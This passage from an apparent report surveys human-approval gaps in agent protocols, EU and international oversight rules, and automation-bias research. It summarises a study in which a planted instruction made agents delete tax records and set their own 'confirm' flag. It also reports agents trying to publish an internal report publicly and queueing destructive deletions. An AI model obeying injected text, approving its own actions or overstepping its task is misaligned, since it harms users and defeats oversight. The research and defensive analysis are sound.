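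| The courier's agent asks for a delivery time | Answer the question | The product, because a program may answer |
| The courier's agent is about to make a non-refundable booking | Approve or refuse | The products at both ends: one has to ask, and the other has to show the request to a person |
| The customer pays while present | Check the order and sign it | AP2, though a trusted company's signature may stand in for the customer's |
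| The assistant pays while the customer is absent | Set limits beforehand | AP2 for the limits, nobody for a look at the final order |
| The customer changes their mind about the delivery | Request cancellation | A2A for the request, nobody for the result |
| The customer disputes the charge | Use the mandates as evidence | AP2 for how to verify them, the products for keeping them |

A customer who is present at the payment step can catch some earlier mistakes, such as the wrong boots in the basket, and refuse to sign. But this step comes too late to prevent harm that doesn't involve the payment. For example, the assistant may already have given the customer's home address to a courier they would not have chosen.

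### Neither side knows whether the other asked

An MCP server receives the same "delete this file" request whether the host prompted the user for approval or the model acted alone, so it cannot verify that a person approved the deletion. The server can send the user a question through elicitation, but only if the host passes it on.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, searched the code repositories of 1,000 servers from the official MCP registry for tools that could do something hard to reverse, such as deleting data or sending money. They estimated that 90 per cent of these tools (95 per cent confidence interval: 82 to 95 per cent) had no confirmation step on the server's side.

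They also traced what 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits do by default. Seven prompt the user before ordinary tool calls. One decides from the labels that servers attach to their tools, one lets a language model decide, and 32 have no approval step. These 32 include all 16 developer kits, most of which offer an approval option or a place to add one.

Yao and colleagues then paired the risky tools with the 25 hosts that are finished applications. In 60.7 per cent of the pairs, the default settings did not enforce human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, which they assessed from documentation, lowered the figure to 47.5 per cent. These are percentages of software pairs, so the share of actual tool calls made without approval could be much higher or lower.

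Some developers rely on the host application to ask the user for confirmation. A server that controls the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default, according to its instructions, "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but many hosts do not. Even servers that do ask often go ahead without an answer. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default use elicitation to ask the user before a destructive action, and 130 of them still run if the host cannot relay the question. Of those 130, 30 proceed without confirmation and 100 accept a "confirm" setting that the model can switch on by itself.

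To see whether models would do so, they gave agents the harmless job of listing some notes and deleting one called "old draft". The list contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. One of the five low-cost models never obeyed it. The other four deleted the tax records in 479 of 960 runs. On a server that required the "confirm" setting, models switched it on in 127 of 169 attempts. The tool's description mentioned the setting, but the planted text didn't. More capable models might resist the planted instruction more often, but a setting that the model controls is still not human approval.

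Changing only the hosts would add many needless prompts. If every host asked the user about any tool not labelled as safe, the unapproved share for applications would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 per cent among the tools that the automatic search had flagged. But among tools that looked risky and turned out not to be, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 per cent.

If servers instead refused to act without an answer from the user, no pair would run an action without approval, but 71 per cent of the pairs with applications would end in a refusal. In 14.4 per cent of pairs across all 41 hosts, the server would refuse because it couldn't detect that the user had already approved the action in the host. A way to pass that approval to the server would avoid these refusals.

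### Making an approval verifiable

Yao and colleagues propose having hosts declare that they obtain human approval. A server could then skip its own approval prompt when the host has already asked, and refuse the request when nobody has. This would be a fairly small addition to MCP, which already has hosts declare their capabilities with every request. The server would still have to trust the declaration, so the proposal would not protect against faulty or malicious hosts.

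AGNTCY proposes a signed authorisation that the server can check for itself. It would contain the agent's identity, the task number, the permitted action, the resource it applies to and a short expiry time. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer's approval allows an agent to restart one payment service, and the server that controls the service can reject any other action. AGNTCY does not issue these authorisations yet.

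The proposal is hard to apply in A2A because a request has no field for the operation. The receiving agent has to infer the operation from ordinary text such as "Restart payments-api in production", which a rule cannot easily check. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender names the operation. This declaration could only narrow the sender's permissions, because otherwise an agent could gain a permission just by declaring it.

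In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that none of ten agent runtimes produces an approval record that an outsider can verify. They propose that the user's own phone sign the exact action. EMILIA Protocol sells a similar check for MCP tools. Before a tool runs, EMILIA's software confirms that a named person recently approved that tool, agent and set of inputs.

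Organisations can also enforce approval without changing the protocol. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers, and can block a call, send it for approval and record the decision. This works well for a company that controls its own network, but an outside server gets no proof that the call was approved, because it receives an ordinary tool call.

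### Neutral protocols or compulsory approval?

Supporters of neutral protocols argue that a protocol should connect systems and leave supervision to people who know the situation. The MCP specification lets developers choose whatever interface suits their needs. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, argues that this looseness lets an organisation impose its own approval policy without presenting it as part of MCP. A hospital might require two signatures for an action that a hobbyist would allow automatically. JAUS left the operator's role open for much the same reason. A host could also always send "approved" without asking anyone, as the delivery robot's console could.

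Supporters of compulsory approval argue that an agent may be compromised or mistaken, so the other party needs evidence that the agent could not have produced alone. PayPal argues that without a common standard for agent payments, companies would face more fraud, incompatible systems and uncertainty about who is accountable. EMILIA Protocol adds that an approval should apply to one action, not a whole session. Yao and colleagues appeal to an old computer security principle that a component should refuse any action it cannot confirm.

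The argument that protocols should stay neutral is convincing against requiring a prompt for every tool call, because users would get too many requests about harmless actions. It is much weaker against a standard way to record an approval. A protocol can define such a record and let each server's operator decide when to require it, just as AP2 defines mandates without determining what anyone buys. Without a standard record, a careful operator has to ask the user again or trust a host they know nothing about.

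AP2 shows that compulsory proof can work in principle, but payments are probably the easiest case. Merchants and card companies can lose money when a customer disputes a charge, so they have a reason to check the proof. The developer of a free file-management server has less reason to turn away hosts that can't supply it.

### Who can change the rules

Anthropic created MCP and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Changes to MCP start as written proposals in a public repository. Each proposal needs a sponsor, and the core maintainers decide whether to accept it. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that MCP previously had no formal policy for removing features, but since July 2026, a feature has to remain for at least twelve months after the maintainers mark it for removal.

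A requirement in an accepted proposal does not always reach the published specification. According to the security firm Mindgard, the proposal for long-running MCP tasks stated that servers MUST check a client's permission on every request about a task. That sentence was missing from the specification published on 28 July 2026.

Tyk's *A2A protocol* reports that the Linux Foundation has hosted A2A since June 2025. A steering committee of member companies oversees it. One file in the project's repository is the authoritative definition of every message. If the project renames part of a message, the old name remains valid until the next major version. Anyone can publish an extension, so an approval record could be added without changing the core protocol, but other agents would not have to support it.

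AP2 is at an earlier stage. Its specification is in a public repository, and AP2 states that standardisation will continue in two working groups of FIDO, the industry alliance behind passkeys. No government body maintains any of the three protocols, though NIST has begun its own work on agent standards.

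## What do standards bodies and regulators now require of AI systems?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The Act is backed by fines, whereas the organisations that maintain agent protocols cannot punish developers who ignore them. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because an organisation uses it in a listed field, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. The oversight rules would therefore normally cover an agent that shortlists job applicants, but not one that books holidays using the same language model.

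### What the overseer must be able to do

The Act puts the main duty on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who do this must be able to:

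- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

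Suppose a company uses AI to rank 400 job applicants. The recruiter might need to know that the system often misjudges people who have changed careers. The recruiter could override the ranking by moving a low-ranked applicant onto the shortlist. Reversing a rejection is harder if the system has already emailed the applicant. Stopping the system safely also takes some design work, because if it halts after 250 applications, it must not treat the other 150 people as rejected.

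Article 14 requires "natural persons" to be able to do these things, so a provider cannot comply by having one agent supervise another. JAUS and FIPA, by contrast, let a program fill the supervisor's role.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable people to intervene "as appropriate and proportionate". For most systems, it does not require anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect, so a person on the loop, in Baum and Laux's terms, can be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

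The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A recruitment system might have a built-in "pause" button and instructions that a trained recruiter should check every tenth rejection. Another article of the Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier call the division of responsibility for automation bias asymmetric. The provider has to make it possible for people overseeing the system to be aware of the bias, although much of it may come from the deployer's workplace, such as a target of 80 applications an hour.

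### When the duty applies

No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to those connected with regulated products. The regulation lists late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the main reasons for the postponement.

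A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment system that went on sale in November 2027 without a stop function could therefore stay on sale without one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

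The European Union also removed machinery, including many robots, from the Act's direct scope. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Another amendment requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### How a technical standard gets legal force

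Article 14 does not specify how quickly a system must stop or how a provider should test for automation bias. Since 1985, EU product law has generally set broad "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, is responsible for the AI standards. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.

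A standard acquires legal effect in four steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular requirements.
2. JTC 21 drafts a standard and national bodies collect comments on it.
3. The Commission checks the finished text against the Act.
4. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

After the fourth step, the document is a harmonised standard that gives a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* explains that authorities must presume that a high-risk system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may comply in another way, but it then has to persuade an assessor or regulator that its solution is good enough. Most companies will probably prefer the standard, so a voluntary document can settle what a legal duty means in practice.

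The European Commission's checks also influence what a standard can contain. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said its criteria include that tests should be reproducible, that the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. Like the ISO/IEC drafting rules, these criteria favour requiring a stop button over requiring enough staff to watch the screen.

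*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) sets out the resulting choice between checklists and trials with real overseers. A checklist takes little work, but a system can pass it even if nobody could oversee the system well. Trials give better evidence, but they take much more work and their results may not carry over to another workplace. For the recruitment system, an assessor could confirm in a minute that an "override" button exists. To find out whether recruiters notice bad rankings, somebody would have to run a trial, plant errors and count how many the recruiters catch.

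### The European drafts

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the standards by August 2025, but told Euronews (2025) that the work would continue into 2026. Their boards then adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the final formal vote if the earlier round of comments and voting went well.

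EN 18286, on quality management, was the first to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider organises its work, such as who checks a design before release. It gives no presumption that the provider's product meets Article 14.

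Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed 35 JTC 21 documents still under development in July. These are the ones closest to human oversight, with EN 18286 for comparison:

| Document | Subject | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
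| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft open for comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026 |

The May dates come from the drafts, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In December 2025, a single planned document still covered human oversight, logging and transparency. AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, cited that planned document in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025). The committee has since given each subject its own part.

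DIN, the German standards body, lists the oversight draft in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It has also published the draft's table of contents, which includes several problems that older documents left to the operator's employer. One heading is "Reaction timeframe", the quantity missing from Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Others cover overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time. Separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on reaching a safe state, closely follow the wording of Article 14.

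The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these names refers to approval before an action. Retrospective review might suit a system that sorts library requests, since a person can correct mistakes the next day. It would be a poor fit for an agent that sends rejection emails, unless the agent waits before sending them. The clause on biometric identification comes close to an approval gate, because its heading calls for technical measures to prevent unreviewed identifications.

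The draft gives no presumption of conformity. JTC 21 must address the comments and the Commission must assess the final text before a provider can rely on it for Article 14.

If the standards fail, the European Commission can write its own "common specifications", which have a similar legal effect. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill gaps. It had also rejected using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, in place of the European standard on quality management, because ISO/IEC 42001 uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act.

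Little of this work is specific to agents. The European Union added a list of codes showing which technologies a testing body is competent to assess. The list places agentic AI under "other emerging AI technologies", separate from generative AI, although most current agents use generative models.

### International definitions of autonomy and control

The international committee on AI, run jointly by ISO and IEC, works separately from JTC 21. Its 2022 vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, calls a system autonomous only if it can change its own goals, or the domain it is meant to work in, without outside intervention, control or oversight. It classes everything below that as automation, graded from level 0, where an operator fully controls the system, to level 5, where the system can perform its whole mission without outside intervention. At level 3, somebody or something must be ready to take over,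 much as in the Level 3 driving rules.

Under the ISO/IEC definition, a drone that chooses and attacks targets by itself is automated rather than autonomous if it cannot change its goals or its domain of use. Under Directive 3000.09, the same drone would be an autonomous weapon. The AI Act uses "autonomy" more loosely still, for the degree to which a system can act without human involvement, and Article 14 requires stronger oversight as autonomy increases. A manufacturer that truthfully describes its product as "not autonomous" in the ISO/IEC sense may therefore still need strong oversight measures under the Act.

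The vocabulary also defines a controllable system as one in which a human "or another external agent" can intervene. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, builds on this idea. It sets out a framework for designing and testing controllability, and covers four matters:

- whether a controller can observe the system's state, and how the system moves from one state to another
- how control passes between controllers, and what the transfer costs
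- how the system should react to uncertainty during a transfer
- how to verify and validate that control works

Transferring control from software to a human operator needs care, as with a warehouse robot carrying a heavy crate. If the software releases control before the operator's console has taken it, nothing controls the robot while it is moving. If the operator takes over without knowing that the crate has shifted, a sharp turn might tip the robot over. The designer has to decide which side holds control until the other confirms, what the operator sees first, and what the robot does if no confirmation arrives. The transfer also takes time and attention, and an operator who needs eight seconds to understand the scene cannot prevent a collision three seconds away.

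TS 8200 thus treats the transfer of control as an engineering problem, whereas JAUS handled it with authority codes and the driving rules with a ten-second warning. But because the external agent can be software, a robot that no person can control could still count as fully controllable under TS 8200, though it would not meet Article 14.

A third document, ISO/IEC 42105, deals specifically with human oversight. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) shows a draft that was open for comment until 16 February 2026, and Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July. As its title indicates, it will offer guidance, not requirements. The European draft covers the same subject but could become much more powerful, because a reference in the Official Journal would give it legal effect.

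### NIST's agent initiative

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 14. In February 2026 NIST, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to help people adopt agents with confidence and to let agents from different makers work together. It has three pillars:

- supporting standards led by industry, and US leadership in international standards bodies
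- supporting open-source protocols for agents, developed by their communities
- research on the security and identity of agents

Human oversight falls under the third pillar rather than having its own, and it appears in two documents that NIST issued shortly before the launch. In January, NIST asked the public how to secure agents against attacks such as prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions for the agent that its user never intended. The request listed human oversight as one group of possible security controls, alongside controls on the model and on the surrounding software, and gave human approval of consequential actions as an example.

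The other document, a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, proposed a project on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do. One of its questions was how to link an agent's identity to a person's to support approvals by a human in the loop. AGNTCY and others are working on a similar problem. A good answer would let a company check who authorised a payment or a deletion.

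So far, oversight in NIST's initiative is mainly a by-product of security. This approach can produce something useful fairly quickly, because engineers can test whether an approval is genuine. It works less well for harm that involves no attack. If a recruiter's agent followed its instructions but rejected good applicants because of a bad ranking method, it would still pass every identity check. The recruiter would need a way to notice and reverse the mistake, which Article 14 requires but a security standard might leave out.

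NIST's documents were requests for comment and imposed no duties. The initiative also included plans for listening sessions on barriers to AI use in particular sectors. Even a finished NIST guideline would normally be voluntary for private companies.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, a month before NIST's launch. It too is voluntary, but it covers oversight much more directly. One of its four parts covers making people meaningfully accountable. The others cover assessing and limiting risks before deployment, technical controls, and the responsibilities of people who use agents.

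The framework advises organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent must wait for human approval. Suitable triggers include actions that are hard to undo, such as permanently deleting records or making a payment, and behaviour that is unusual for the agent. The framework also warns about automation bias and recommends that organisations train overseers and regularly check that the oversight still works. Approval requests should be easy to understand, so a manager would see "pay €4,000 to a supplier you have not used before" rather than a long technical log.

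These recommendations fit the way agents work better than Article 14 does. The European text was written for systems in general, and it mainly describes a person who interprets an output and may override it. An agent may take 50 small actions before it produces anything like an output, and Singapore's checkpoints place the person between those actions. However, companies in Singapore are not legally required to follow the framework, whereas a provider that ignores Article 14 after December 2027 risks a fine.

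The table separates requirements from guidance as of early December 2026.

| Document | Does it set requirements? | Who has to follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Yes | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EN 18286 | Yes, for quality management | Nobody, but following it gives a presumption of conformity |
| prEN 18229-3 | Only in draft | Nobody yet |
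| ISO/IEC 22989 | No, it defines terms | Nobody, unless another document adopts its terms |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | It gives a framework for controllability | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | No, it is draft guidance | Nobody |
| NIST's initiative | Not in its opening documents | Nobody |
| Singapore's framework | No, it gives recommendations | Nobody |

### Should private committees decide questions of rights?

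The Act requires two people to verify a face-recognition match separately, but does not explain how to keep their judgments independent. That detail can determine how much protection a person gets. Suppose a system wrongly matches a traveller to a wanted person, and each reviewer would confirm one false match in ten. Both would confirm the match in one case in a hundred if they judged independently, but in one case in ten if the second reviewer saw the first one's answer and always copied it. The draft standard has a clause on keeping reviewers independent, so JTC 21 may decide which figure is closer to the truth.

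Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this arrangement in July 2025. It argued that the people who write harmonised standards should work as openly as other lawmakers, because the EU's Court of Justice treated these standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). The group said that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards, and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings.

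The European Commission defended the system on several grounds. Writing technical specifications takes industry expertise, and companies are the main users of the standards. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and a standard has no legal effect until the Commission has checked it and published its reference. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and member states or the European Parliament can object to a standard afterwards. The Commission also pays for other groups to take part. On average, it gives the European consumer body for standards €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' confederation €366,000, for all their standards work.

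The two sides disagree about who takes part in JTC 21, and outsiders cannot easily check. The Commission cited a committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. But it held no official figures, and the membership list it could see showed only which national body had appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations. The Commission also argued that it had to refuse access to preparatory documents because publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

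Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts in the process over participation and working methods, and a tension between speed and technical quality. The small drafting group of October 2025 favoured speed. It may have helped rescue the timetable, but it also meant that fewer people wrote the text.

The Commission argues convincingly that engineers are needed, because they know how fast a system can stop and what a safe state is. Its case for secrecy is weaker. A public comment period helps only those who know that a clause matters and can respond in about two months, and publishing an expert's employer would not make the standard less technical. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that important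 transparency issues remained, given the standards' possible effect on fundamental rights. She noted that the court had required access to finished standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. She closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission, according to the case record for the reply (European Commission, 2026).

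## Does oversight written into a design work in use?

Once Article 14 applies, a recruiter will be able to override a bad ranking, but only if they notice it is bad. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people notice a machine's mistakes.

### Monitoring with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), half of the 80 student volunteers had the computer's help. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who flew without it did better. *Automation*, a summary of the research for NASA, reports that the computer modestly improved performance on events it handled correctly, but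 that students who had it were more likely to miss the events it failed to flag than students who had only their instruments.

Researchers call this an omission error. Following wrong advice is a commission error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both in 120 senior medical students, who prescribed for nine simulated cases. In the simplest cases, the students missed 38.3 per cent fewer prescribing errors with correct software support than with no support, and 33.3 per cent more with incorrect support. They also accepted 65.8 per cent of false alarms.

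By these figures, software that was right more than about 47 per cent of the time would do more good than harm, counting only missed errors. An aid can therefore be worth having even if its users are poor at catching its mistakes.

Experience only partly protects people from following an AI's wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The AI was simulated, so these results may not carry over to a real clinic.

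Some obvious remedies have had disappointing results. In another experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that two-person crews missed as many events as individuals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

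### The Patriot's veto

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three crew members. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts it. In 1992, Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, had warned the Army against relying on automatic mode.

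The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that the aircraft's identification system, which should have answered Patriot's electronic challenge, had a fault that the crew did not know about. Patriot's software classified the descending Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The classification rules were very broad because programmers had based them on such missiles worldwide rather than only those Iraq had.

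The Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. Most of their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture, which might have revealed the software's mistake. They had also learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

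The Ministry of Defence gives the crew's decision time as about one minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. Neither source explains the difference. It affects the lesson because a crew with a radio link to headquarters might have time to use it in a minute, but in ten seconds could do little more than react to the symbol on the screen.

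After this accident, commanders put the launchers on standby so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but not fire until somebody had taken a second look. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley reports that the officer only meant to prepare. But with the system in automatic mode, making a launcher ready removed the last barrier to firing, and Patriot fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

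The official review by the Defense Science Board (2005) identified three main shortfalls:

- The electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
- Air defence units did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's operating rules, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks, but the war involved nine enemy missile engagements among some 41,000 allied flights.

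The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training, but it did not condemn automation itself. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because eight of the nine engagements clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did. Hawley also accepts that operators need a highly automatic mode when many missiles arrive at once.

The Army later revised its training and its chain of command for firing decisions. It planned to give the firing decision to a larger team at battalion headquarters, and tested this with new software in 2006. Hawley found that mistaken shots at friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent in the test. He thought this was partly because the soldiers had been poorly prepared. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic,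 even if its manual calls for human control.

### How people answer an agent's requests

Users of coding agents face approval requests much more often than Patriot crews did, usually with far less at stake. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published usage data in February 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, according to The Greek Courier's copy of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Blockchain News gives the study's main figures, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the later ones.

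| What users did | Share | Published |
|---|---|---|
| New users let the agent run a whole session without approvals | About 20 per cent of sessions | February 2026 |
| Users with about 750 sessions did the same | Over 40 per cent of sessions | February 2026 |
| New users interrupted the agent | About 5 per cent of turns | February 2026 |
| Experienced users interrupted it | About 9 per cent of turns | February 2026 |
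| Users approved a permission request | 97 per cent of requests | August 2026 |
| Users rejected a plan | 39 per cent of plans | August 2026 |
| Users started a session with permission checks bypassed | 25 per cent of sessions | August 2026 |

Experienced users appear to move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reproduces Anthropic's interpretation that these users let the agent work and intervene only when needed. This could be a sensible way to supervise, but an interruption rate does not show whether users stopped the right actions. They may also interrupt more because they are no longer asked to approve or refuse each action.

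The February figures on automatic approval come from people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day, so the experienced group is made up of very heavy users. The data also covers only one company's coding tool.

The 97 per cent approval rate does not prove that users are careless either. If 97 of every 100 requested commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97. A test of how well people review commands has to include dangerous ones.

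Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those it judges risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it allowed, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

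This is strong evidence that people review routine requests poorly, though it may exaggerate the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that organisations using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. The company made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026.

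### Where approval helped

The same data gives some support to human approval. Users reject plans 13 times as often as they reject single commands. Plans arrive less often and state what the agent is trying to do, so they are probably easier to judge. In some of those rejections, users must have changed their minds rather than caught a mistake, and Anthropic does not report how many rejections prevented harm.

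Problems caught by gates that combine software with a person are better documented. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. In another session, an agent queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors, and the classifier flagged the commands before they ran. These are Anthropic's own examples, and in both cases the software detected the problem.

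Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. An AI model graded the harm. Because the sessions had all been flagged, the figures do not show how often harm occurs in ordinary sessions.

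There is much less evidence of people catching serious errors by themselves. This may be partly because prevented accidents leave little trace. For example, nobody writes an incident report when a user refuses to let an agent delete a folder.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agent designs weaken the abilities that oversight requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

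They did not run a new experiment. The evidence they cite varies in how closely it concerns agents:

- Research on older automation found that people lose skills and awareness of the situation when they stop doing a task themselves.
- Experienced developers who supervised coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would do what its plan described, or that code was correct because it passed its tests.
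- People who used a language model to write essays had weaker connectivity between brain regions, which Mitchell and colleagues call initial evidence.
- Users of coding agents have described the work as dull and said that they struggle to pay attention.

This is good evidence that people pay less attention to a machine that usually works, but weaker evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a single session, so tiredness or habit could explain it. Patriot is a better example of lost skill. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing found that some of the officers' skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied. However, the briefing attributed this to 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, not to the automation itself.

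Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened. Developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the training could reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later mistakes even harder to notice.

They also propose remedies, which a reader could doubt even while accepting the diagnosis. Developers could have users record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so that a person can review them together. Employers could schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and make sure the reviewer does not benefit from a quick approval. They could also plant known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them.

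Some of these measures come from earlier research and others are new, but Mitchell and colleagues do not test them together. They acknowledge that users may dislike tools that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and the user has to follow its plan while it is under way.

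### Nine seconds at PocketOS

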